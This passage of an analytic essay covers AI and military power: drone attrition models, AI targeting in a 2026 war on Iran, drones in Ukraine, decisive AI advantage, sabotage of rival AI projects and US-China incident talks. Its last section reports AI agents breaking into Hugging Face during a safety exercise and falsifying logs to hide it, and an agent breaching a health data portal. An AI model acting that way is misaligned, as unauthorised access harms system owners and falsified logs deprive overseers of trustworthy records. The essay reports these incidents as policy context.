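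d*B*/d*t* = −*aA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*.

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers wins. A side with twice as many aircraft can therefore match an enemy whose aircraft are four times as good, because it fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

In RAND's example, 300 fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone, meet 950 drones. A force's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The study gives Germany's Me 262 jet the same nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51 in 1945, and the researchers think it is about as large an edge as anyone could expect against a capable enemy.

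A force with three times as many aircraft can match one whose aircraft are each nine times as effective. The larger force would also cost 36 per cent less in total, since each of its aircraft costs 4.7 times less. If both sides spent the same amount, the expensive aircraft would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective to match the cheaper ones. This comparison leaves out fuel and bases, and cheap aircraft are useful only if they have the range to reach the battle.

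The law fails when aircraft can't all find and fire at one another. If both sides shoot blindly into an area, each side's losses also depend on how many targets it has there, and the quantity that stays constant becomes *aA* − *bB*. Numbers then matter no more than quality. The 300 fighters are as strong as 2,700 drones, and they win with about 194 left. A stealthy force that could detect the enemy while staying hidden would do better still. So two of RAND's findings partly conflict, because numbers matter less if hiding gets easier.

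Missiles often arrive together, which also breaks the assumption of steady losses in Lanchester's laws. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) uses these laws together with the *salvo equations* of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In Hughes's model, a fleet loses ships only to the missiles its defences fail to stop. If it can stop 20 and one hit sinks a ship, 20 well-aimed missiles sink nothing, but 30 could sink ten ships. A steadily growing arsenal would have little effect until the attacker could fire more missiles than the defence could stop, as the threshold thesis predicts.

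Real battles have not followed the law closely either. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes reported in 2004 that none of the basic Lanchester laws was a very good fit for the daily losses at Kursk in 1943 or in the Ardennes in 1944. The model also leaves out skill, which Biddle thinks matters more than equipment.

Where the law does hold, it favours the state that can build the most. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that cheap drones could help the United States deter a power with larger forces. But that power could build them too, and could keep its numerical advantage if it had more factories.

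### Escalation at machine speed

The argument that machine speed matters starts from Boyd's decision cycle. If machines let one side find targets and order attacks in minutes, an opponent who waits for human approval will respond to a situation that has already changed. The opponent can keep up by letting machines decide as well, which gives the first side a reason to remove more human checks. Both sides might end up leaving these decisions to machines even if they would prefer to keep people in control.

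Scharre worries that such machines could start or widen a war by accident. In *Army of None* (2018) he compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because of automated trading, and then largely recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can halt a war between two states' machines. Horowitz is more concerned about what governments do beforehand, and argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that fear of losing to a faster opponent could lead states to field autonomous weapons too early or to strike first in a crisis. He also notes that commanders want weapons they can control, which limits the pressure to delegate.

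No known war has started this way. Missiles already gave governments a reason to hand over the decision to fire, but in normal conditions they kept it, partly because submarines made it safe to wait. Conventional forces that can survive a first attack might also make it safe to wait.

The gain from speed also shrinks as decisions get faster. At the pace of the German advance in 1940, cutting the French response time from two days to six hours would have made France's estimate of the German position nearly 60 kilometres more accurate, but a further cut to six minutes would have improved it by only about 8 kilometres more. In missile defence a few seconds can matter, which is why warships have carried automatic guns for decades. Cyber attacks can also be very fast, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents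 for such attacks within a few years.

### AI targeting in the war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest test of AI targeting so far. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that Maven drew on more than 150 data sources and helped cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) gives the American military's own totals for the first day and for 9 April, and Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) gives a count from the Trump administration.

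| Day of the war | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Vision of Humanity |
| 6 | 2,000 | 200 | NDTV |
| 32 | 11,000 | 346 | Democracy Now! |
| 41 | 13,000 | 222 | Vision of Humanity |

These totals are rounded, and sources disagree on them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the campaign's total at 13,000 after one month. Newsmax reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day. On all these figures, the first day was exceptional and the pace then settled at a much lower level.

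A reviewer in The Spectator argues that the opening burst owed more to advance planning than to AI, and that the later pace was roughly the same as in Iraq in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said the attack was twice the scale of the opening "shock and awe" bombardment of 2003. Both could be right, since Cooper was speaking in the first week and the reviewer was comparing the later pace.

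Logistics and tired crews probably explain the slower pace. Each strike needs an aircraft or missile, a crew and a munition, so an air force that can deliver only 400 strikes a day gains nothing if software finds it 800 targets. The supply of targets is also limited. O'Connor reports, citing Axios, that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted.

Checking the targets is harder to speed up. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes the Maven software, said that one person had prepared 2,000 targets in two weeks, while 50 to 100 people had needed six months to prepare 1,000 for the 2003 war. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and nobody independent seems to have verified it. If it is true, that person had about five minutes for each target, even working twelve hours every day.

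On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Democracy Now! gives more than 170. Media reports citing American officials confirmed US involvement and described outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, so AI's part in the mistake remains uncertain. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can make the same errors faster. An error rate of only 1 per cent across 13,000 targets would mean 130 mistaken strikes.

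Some supporters of AI targeting say that it reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence of this. The paper also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which the Maven software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. American helicopters attacked it, killing two farm labourers and maiming a third, according to the survivor, though the US military rejected his claim. Civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it, so outsiders can't tell whether the software was responsible.

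AI helped the United States hit a thousand targets in a day, but it did not make Iran's government give in. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### Drones in Ukraine

Two influential studies argued that drones had changed war less than people thought. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues examined the use of drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that air defences, jamming and concealment could still beat drones, so the long-running contest between hiding and detection continued. Biddle extended his theory to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). He pointed out that tank losses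 there were not unusual by the standards of the world wars, and that attacks still failed against prepared defences and broke through poorly defended fronts.

Both appeared before armies used small *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, in very large numbers. According to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), these drones appeared at the front in 2023 because of a shortage of artillery shells. Ukraine's security council said Ukrainian industry could build more than 8 million of them a year by 2026. Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said Russian firms could build more than 15,000 a day, about as many as they built in a month in 2023. That is a thirtyfold rise in three years, or roughly a tripling each year.

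The casualty figures have changed just as much. Latvian intelligence estimated in January 2026 that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides in Ukraine, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible for 3 in 4 casualties in Ukraine*. Drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties in September, or 71 per cent, according to Ukrainian official figures in Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The Ukrainian defence ministry's count of successful drone strikes rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June, according to Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026).

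Most of these numbers come from one side in the war. Ukrainian units also earn points for filmed hits and can exchange those points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as possible. But the ministry says it checks the videos, and the Latvian estimate is similar.

The figures weaken Calcara and colleagues' claim, at least near the front. Danger from drones now extends about 20 kilometres, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* quotes the analyst Michael O'Hanlon as saying that the war has "revolutionized the close fight", though mainly along a static front.

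They weaken Biddle's argument less, because it is mainly about whether armies can break through. Artillery caused most of the casualties in the trench warfare of the First World War too, and neither side could easily break through. Latvian intelligence likewise concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely and that Western support remains decisive. Each side has copied the other quickly enough to prevent a lasting lead. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, judged that the balance in drone warfare had moved towards Russia after late 2024, but in spring 2026 Portal Obronny put Ukraine ahead by 1.3 to 1 in strike drones.

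So far, the war in Ukraine tests RAND's argument about quantity better than it tests the effect of machine speed, because human pilots still make the decisions in most drone attacks. Jamming gives both armies a reason to hand those decisions to the drones. If most drones begin to choose their own targets, the war will also test whether faster decisions can break a stalemate that millions of cheap weapons have helped create.

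## Could a lead in AI decide the balance between states?

Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones too quickly for either to keep a lead. A lead in advanced AI might last longer, because AI can speed up the work of building better AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the extreme outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, which gives its holder advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by the research group Forethought, 2025).

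The argument that AI could give one country such an advantage has four premises.

1. One project gets ahead of the others.
2. Its lead grows, because AI takes over AI research.
3. The country turns that lead into military or economic power.
4. Rivals can't catch up or stop the project in time.

All four have to be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only about a 24 per cent chance.

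### Who is ahead, and by how much

Bostrom compared the gap between the leading projects with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it together, with none far ahead. He thought a change lasting months or a few years could end either way.

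The leaders in AI are currently close together. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the United States and China are probably also only months apart.

The four-month figure does not measure the gap between those two countries, although many of the best open models are Chinese. It compares models that companies have released, so it leaves out anything better that a company is using only in-house. It also does not account for quantity, and a country with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model.

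The gap might also widen if the leaders became more secretive. Forethought points out that OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, with one graph of the results, made such models much easier to reproduce. When companies sell access to a model, competitors can also train on its answers. A government that wanted to protect a lead could stop both the announcements and the sales, at some cost to the companies.

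### How a lead grows without a jump

If one project is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times its rival's.

| Capability doubles every | Value of a four-month lead | Value of a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months until AI can do most AI research, and every month after that. When the leader reaches that point, a rival four months behind has half its capability. Over the next four months the leader doubles four times and the rival only once, so the leader ends up with 16 times the rival's capability. The rival then speeds up as well, so the ratio stays at 16.

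The leader's capability in this example rises smoothly, by about 2.3 per cent a day, with no sudden jump. The lead is still four months long, but much more progress happens in that time.

"Capability" here could mean the length of task that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months. AI that can complete tasks 16 times as long doesn't make a country 16 times as powerful, so the table shows how a gap can widen but not how much the gap matters politically. At the recent pace, four months of progress adds about 5 points on Epoch AI's index. At four times that pace, it would add about 19 points, nearly half the difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

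In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that, once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. At three times the recent pace, a four-month lead would amount to a factor of 8, and at ten times the pace, a factor of about a thousand.

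These are guesses about a process nobody has seen, and the feedback from AI research could weaken if experiments need more chips. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if progress also depends on better chips and more chip factories, power is likely to be spread among more countries, because the supply chain crosses many borders.

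The advantage is also temporary. If the leader's progress stalls, a rival on the same path will catch up four months later, so the leader has to turn its lead into something more durable before then.

### From a better model to more power

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They consider the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else more important than any single weapon.

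But Gilli and Gilli's work on fighter aircraft suggests that turning a design into a complex weapon takes years of testing, and AI can shorten only some of it. Nuclear weapons also make dominance very hard to achieve. If a rival could still launch 1,000 warheads, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would let ten through. Few leaders would accept that, so a state with a seemingly enormous AI lead might gain little from it in a dispute with a nuclear power.

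Forethought's essay describes a peaceful route, in which the leading country simply outgrows everyone else. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size forever. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. (Most economists, Forethought concedes, don't expect AI to speed up growth much.) In the simplest version of this model, output follows

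*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the pace. This means that 1/*Y* falls by the same amount each year in every country. Take one country with an output of 2 and another with an output of 1. Their values of 1/*Y* are 0.5 and 1. Once both have fallen by 0.4, the outputs are 10 and about 1.7. Once both have fallen by 0.49, they are 100 and just under 2. A lead of two to one has become a lead of fifty to one, although both countries followed the same rule.

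Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others without being outgrown.

Forethought thinks AI might let the United States produce more than the rest of the world combined. It says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The American share is already about a quarter and can't rise eightfold, so this presumably refers to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The comparison looks generous, because Angus Maddison's standard estimates put Britain at about 3 per cent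 of world output in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870. A threefold rise in the ratio would take the United States to half of world output, level with everyone else combined. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc is better placed than one country.

No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are the obvious example. Forethought argues that even if a sudden end to trade cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, a leader whose economy doubled every year, or even every week, would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

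Forethought finds it much harder to rule out that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling their AI's services abroad. Workers in a German factory might use an American model to learn to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own country richer. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending the current controls on chip exports.

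A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that copying would become harder once AI did the research, because human staff would no longer know the important secrets and foreign governments would have nobody to recruit as a spy. This is a fair point about theft, but it doesn't address the robots in Germany.

In a similar calculation, Forethought supposes that a single company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years.

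A RAND model covering 2025 to 2045 gives much smaller effects. In the model, adopting AI agents, which can act on their own, could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. After twenty years, an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year would be about twice as large as it would have been without them. That would greatly affect the balance of power, but it is the kind of gap that Gilpin and other gradualists have described.

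### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the argument misjudges how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They separate advances in AI methods from the products that use them, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work, and they argue that rapid progress in methods doesn't make the later steps rapid.

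One of their examples is a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its developer tested it, but it missed about two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Organisations learn about such failures only through use, so they have good reason to adopt these programs slowly where mistakes can kill.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in Denmark in eleven occupations that AI was likely to affect. AI users saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, with no significant effect on pay or hours. But both studies used data from 2024 or earlier, when models were much weaker than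 those of 2026.

Armies face their own obstacles to adoption, such as the eight that Steckler lists for the American military. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology. War speeds up adoption, but even in Ukraine the shift to FPV drones took about three years. If two armies each need three years to absorb a new system, a four-month head start gives an advantage for only four months, and an army that organises itself better could start later and still finish first. This is close to Ding's argument that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it.

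The normal-technology view is only a limited argument against a decisive advantage, for two reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case doesn't directly cover the most dangerous use. An AI company that uses its own models for research also avoids many of the delays they describe, because it needs no customers and can experiment freely on its own software. Slow adoption is therefore a better objection to the claim that a lead quickly turns into power than to the claim that the lead grows.

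### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Even if a leading project could eventually dominate the world, its rivals might not wait for it to finish. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define *superintelligence* as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue roughly as follows.

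1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, and no promise to use it peacefully would reassure them.
2. Its rivals can sabotage the project. The largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
3. Rivals will therefore threaten sabotage, and a state that expects it will not try to dominate.

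They call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The comparison is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM would act before the dangerous project was complete. It would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and could go on to bomb data centres or threaten other targets.

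Critics doubt that states could tell when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. Hendrycks proposes a red line for AI at the point where a large fleet of AIs does fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that this is far too late. The share of research that AI does will also rise gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Rivals would need inspections to see how close it was, but MAIM is supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening sabotage.

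Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a reasonable reply about vagueness in general, but a research program inside a company isn't visible to everyone, as a destroyed power grid would be.

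Sabotage may not work well enough either. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in a RAND newsletter, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

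The MIRI essay considers it a serious flaw that sabotage would only delay a project, but in a close race a delay may be enough. A six-month setback would turn a four-month lead into a two-month deficit. If capability doubled every month, the leader would go from 16 times ahead to four times behind, and would then have every reason to sabotage its rival in return. The essay describes war games in which players retaliated this way, and AI progress on both sides slowed but didn't stop. Sabotage does much less for a country that is years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country, perhaps Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

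As Hendrycks and Khoja say, much of the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Their proposals for talks, inspections and a known sequence of responses could make a misunderstanding less likely to lead to an attack. The threat itself is harder to defend because it commits governments to attack on evidence that their own intelligence services may dispute.

### Preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when a state would use force over *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. If it comes, they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

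Here the leader has a reason to attack the laggard, rather than the other way around as is usually assumed. In Powell's terms, a state with a monopoly expects to decline, because its lead will disappear when others catch up. It may also be able to attack with few losses while the lead lasts. The nearest precedent is mildly reassuring, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly.

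Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the published RAND version, which lists four factors that affect the risk of attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and rapid change, with lasting benefits for whoever gets there first. It falls if AI spreads slowly enough for others to catch up.

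The danger therefore depends on what leaders believe as much as on what AI can do. In RAND exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the US government's normal procedures. Clark sees a dilemma in warning leaders how powerful AI could become, because the warning may also make them readier to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that influential people in China seem more likely than their US counterparts to doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts would give China less reason to attack early, but if they are wrong, China could get a worse surprise later.

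One way to discourage an attack is to make it less effective. The RAND paper suggests spreading AI work over many protected data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a strategy around resilience, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if cyberattacks couldn't reach AI projects, missiles would be the only credible threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

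The Cold War only partly supports the case for resilience. A missile submarine can survive an attack and retaliate, but it doesn't become more powerful over time. A protected AI project might, so protecting it could make one state feel safe but alarm its rival more. Resilience looks safest if neither side expects a decisive advantage, which is also when a preventive attack is least likely.

### What governments did in 2026

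The incidents that got governments talking in 2026 involved AI agents doing things nobody had told them to do. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

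In late September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. The two official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government still calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

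The statements don't define an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

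Such a channel could prevent a war caused by an accident. If an agent escaped from an American company and damaged a Chinese power station, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the damage was unintended. The hotline of 1963 had a similar purpose. But a channel would not stop a deliberate bid for dominance. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship allowed.

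In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was under way and the two countries were establishing the warning channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could help the two governments agree on which abilities are dangerous, but without inspections neither would know whether the other had a model with those abilities.
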